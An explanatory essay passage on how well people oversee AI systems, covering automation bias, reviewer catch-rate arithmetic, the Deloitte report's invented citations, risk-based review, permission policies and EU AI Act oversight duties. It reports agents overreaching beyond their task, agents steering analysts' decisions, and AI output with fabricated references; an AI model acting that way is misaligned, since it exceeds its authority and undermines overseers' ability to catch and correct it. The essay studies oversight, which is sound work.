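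Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended largely on which was more accurate to begin with. In one experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

The condition for self-correction also applies here. When an AI is right 73% of the time, reviewers improve on it only if the share of its wrong answers they correct is more than 2.7 times (0.73 divided by 0.27) the share of its right answers they change to wrong ones. The people who knew birds could do this, but those judging hotel reviews could not, because their own judgments were little better than guesses and they couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule.

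The AI systems in these experiments are now old. If the pattern still holds, it is harder for a reviewer to improve on a better model's answers, because fewer of them are wrong and the reviewer has more chances to change a good answer for the worse.

A large Swedish trial, MASAI, had more encouraging results (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without an AI. Without the AI, two radiologists read each scan. With it, the AI first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, then two radiologists read the scans that scored 10 and one read the rest. Screening with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. It also needed 44% fewer readings and caused barely more false alarms. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it doesn't contradict the average result from 2024, but it shows that people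 with an AI can do clearly better than people alone when the AI directs their attention.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it as they would check a colleague's. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments from July 2026 by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. People who saw the AI's suggestions, which were deliberately wrong, were much less willing to admit they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones barely reduced the effect.

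An AI that is always wrong is an extreme case, and people would presumably learn to distrust it over time. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia warns that in ordinary work an AI may instead be reliable for months, so employees get used to checks that rarely change anything. Their employer still expects them to notice when the AI fails.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which even dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also describes an experiment in which people anchored on a model's score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

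Reviewers can trust machines too little as well as too much. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes radiologists who worked with CheXpert, a tool for reading scans. They frequently overrode its confident predictions, and when its predictions were uncertain, they frequently gave up their own better ones for its worse ones. Telling them to be more sceptical would have corrected the second mistake but made the first one worse. They needed to know when the tool was likely to be right, and it gave them little help with that.

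#### Missing context

The radiologists also had information that CheXpert lacked, such as the patient's medical history. Reviewers have most to offer when they know something the AI doesn't. The workshop owner, for example, may know that her hinge supplier's founder has just died and see that a brisk letter would be wrong this week.

A reviewer can also know less than the agent. If the assistant has read an email about the flood and the owner has not, she may needlessly change a suitably gentle letter, or approve a harsh one because it doesn't mention the flood. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in model judges that could not see the source material. Similarly, people who sold their belongings through Claude in Project Deal could not see the better prices another agent would have got.

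In the analyst experiment, a reviewer would have learned little from the decision alone, since both options were respectable. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* concludes that oversight requires more than checking an agent's final decision. It suggests that a knowledgeable user could challenge the agent's choices during the analysis. That study did not test this, because each agent worked through a single session without guidance. In the analyst experiment, people could question the agent throughout, and they still mostly took its side.

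#### Volume

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes three positions for a human overseer. A workshop owner who is "in the loop" approves every letter. One who is "on the loop" watches the letters go out and steps in when something looks wrong. One who is "over the loop" sets the aims and looks at the results once a month. According to the book, a person cannot approve every action of an agent that plans and acts over a long task.

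Anthropic's study of its own staff, as reported by Inc. Russia, found that the combined working hours of the company's agents overtook those of its employees in March 2026 and were six times as high by August. At that ratio, an employee who needed ten minutes to review each hour of an agent's work would spend all her time reviewing. The number of code changes engineers submitted grew fivefold in six months. Agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to reply, which puts constant pressure on people to answer quickly.

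Anthropic's employees use agents far more than most people do. Still, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes difficulties that any user could face. Someone who works with an agent has to pursue her own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and anticipating problems. She also has to follow a large, varied stream of information, which most agents present in a form that suits their own processing. When decisions become routine, people make them quickly and automatically, and early evidence suggests that they mostly deal with programming agents this way.

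### A report that nobody had checked

The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte's published report cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors. The first he noticed was a book attributed to a law professor he knew of, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The firm did not publicly confirm that the AI had caused the errors. The commissioning department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

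A clerk with a library catalogue could have checked whether the cited books existed. Neither side has published an account of who read the report before it came out, so we can't tell whether its reviewers trusted the references, had too little time or assumed that someone else had checked them. Rudge had no access that the reviewers lacked, but he knew the field and had not spent months working on the document.

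The mistakes were also of a kind that outside readers can find. If a model had instead persuaded the consultants to judge the welfare system by one reasonable measure rather than another, there would have been no missing book for Rudge to notice.

### How much a review catches

Suppose a company's agent writes 1,000 letters, of which 5% have a serious fault. A reviewer who reads them all catches 70% of the faulty ones and rejects 5% of the good ones. She stops 35 of the 50 faulty letters and lets 15 through. She also rejects about 48 of the 950 good letters, so more than half of the letters she rejects are good.

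For N outputs, of which a share b is bad, the results are

bad outputs released = N × b × (1 − v × c)

good outputs rejected = N × (1 − b) × v × r

where v is the share she reviews, c is the share of bad outputs she catches when she reviews them, and r is the share of good ones she wrongly rejects. The table shows what happens if she reads a random one in five, or if her catch rate falls to 30%.

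| | Faulty letters stopped | Faulty letters sent | Good letters rejected | Faulty share of letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Reads all, catches 70% | 35 | 15 | 48 | 1.6% |
| Reads one in five, catches 70% | 7 | 43 | 10 | 4.4% |
| Reads all, catches 30% | 15 | 35 | 48 | 3.7% |
| Reads one in five, catches 30% | 3 | 47 | 10 | 4.8% |

A tired reviewer who reads every letter stops twice as many faulty ones as a careful reviewer who reads a fifth of the letters. But at three minutes a letter, reading them all takes 50 hours, while reading a fifth takes 10. The company might also not notice that the tired reviewer's catch rate had fallen from 70% to 30%, because her total rejections would drop only from about 83 to 63.

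A random sample is more useful for finding out what is going wrong. If several of the 200 letters offer a discount that the company doesn't give, someone can correct the agent's instructions to prevent the same mistake. Even then, the company has to check the rejected letters again, because the careful reviewer rejects about 17 of the 200, or 8%, although only 5% are faulty.

A second careful reviewer would reduce the faulty letters sent from 15 to about 5, but she would also reject about 45 more good letters. The reduction would be smaller if she tended to miss the same faults the first reviewer missed, as Project Vend's AI chief executive did.

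The example probably underestimates how many good letters a reviewer would reject. The maintainers in METR's study turned down 32% of the changes that their projects had already accepted. A reviewer that strict would reject 304 of the company's good letters.

### Asking for the person's view first

According to Mediafax, Anthropic's researchers suggest that an agent could ask for the expert's opinion before giving its own, present the arguments for both options, and leave certain decisions to people. The experiment did not test these proposals.

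It does offer a hint about the first. Among analysts who had already stated a view, 60% followed the agent when it disagreed with them and 94% did when it agreed. These average 77%, compared with 86% across all choices, so analysts who stated a view first may have been somewhat harder to influence. But analysts chose whether to do so, and those who did may have been more confident or known more about the choice. Even in this group, the agent's preference shifted decisions by about 53 percentage points.

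Asking first would still leave a useful record. If an analyst wrote down "yield per hectare" and an hour later chose yield per unit of cost, a colleague could ask what had changed her mind. Without the note, she might not remember that she had changed it. Over many projects, an employer could count how often people adopt the agent's choice and how often the agent adopts theirs.

The workshop owner could do much the same by deciding how firm the letter to the supplier should be before she reads the draft. This takes a minute, and she can't do it for every letter. It is most useful when the choice matters and several answers are reasonable, because checking the facts won't help her choose between them.

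Hearing both sides may work better against a one-sided argument. If an assistant had to argue for waiting another week as well as for cancelling, the owner could compare the two cases. But the same model would write both, and it could make one more attractive without saying anything false.

### Putting attention where the risk is

A reviewer who has time for only 200 of the 1,000 letters can review the riskiest ones instead of a random sample. Suppose the 200 riskiest letters contain 30 of the 50 faulty ones. With a 70% catch rate, she stops 21 faulty letters, compared with 7 in a random sample of 200. She also wrongly rejects slightly fewer good letters, because the riskiest group contains fewer of them.

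The results depend heavily on how the company identifies the risky letters. If models rate letters as poorly as they rated finished code in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, choosing letters by the agent's own confidence would hardly improve on a random sample. The risk scores in the Swedish screening trial were useful because they predicted fairly well which scans showed cancer.

A company can also sort letters by how serious a mistake would be, which a program can often work out from the text. It could have a person review every letter that threatens to cancel an order, promises more than £1,000 or goes to a new customer. A letter that only confirms an order number can go out unread. This rule won't catch every faulty letter, but it means a person checks the ones that are hardest to take back. The reviewer also has fewer letters to read, so she may stay alert for longer.

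### Approving limits in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that people were less safe when they wrote a policy beforehand and left the agent to work within it than when they approved its actions as it worked. In the first sample of 94 people, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the agent should have done) than approval during the work, and 19 points less than an automatic setting.

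Only 16 people in that sample wrote policies, so the size of the difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 40 points. The policies may have helped the agent complete the actions a task required, but by a few points at most.

The participants with policies also had to decide on some actions as they came up. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% for people who had no policy and reviewed actions as the agent worked. This analysis was exploratory. The participants with policies may have relaxed because they believed their policy had already dealt with anything dangerous. Writing a good policy is also hard, because the writer has to foresee what an agent might try.

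Participants who approved actions one at a time did better, but they still let through two in five of the overreaching actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. In response, Claude Code offers a "Plan Mode", which shows users everything the agent intends to do. They can edit the plan, approve it as a whole and still interrupt later. Anthropic thinks people most want to use their judgement on the overall plan. This is plausible, but Anthropic makes the product and gives no test of how many bad plans people catch.

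For the workshop, the agent's plan might be to ask the supplier for a new date, wait two days, and then get a price from another firm. The owner can judge that in half a minute. But the plan doesn't cover what the agent will do if the supplier replies that its warehouse has flooded, so she would need to tell the agent to bring any such news to her.

When software enforces a limit, like the one on a payment card, the user doesn't have to think through a policy. These limits suit anything a program can measure, such as money, recipients or dates. The owner also gets fewer requests, and those she does get are more likely to need her judgement.

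### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

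These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply most of them from August 2026, but in July it passed a law postponing them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that orders hinges or negotiates an internet bill would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

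Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Meta learned from one of the contractors who made Muse's calls that people do not automatically have that competence. Authority matters too, since OpenAI released its GPT-4o update even though its testers had sensed that something was wrong.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two conditions for meaningful human control. The system's behaviour must respond to a person's reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood it and could have influenced it. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment appear to meet the second condition easily. They were qualified, they could have overruled the agent at any point, and they could explain every choice. An auditor who traced a choice of method back to one of them would probably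 have stopped there, without discovering that a coin toss had determined the agent's recommendation.
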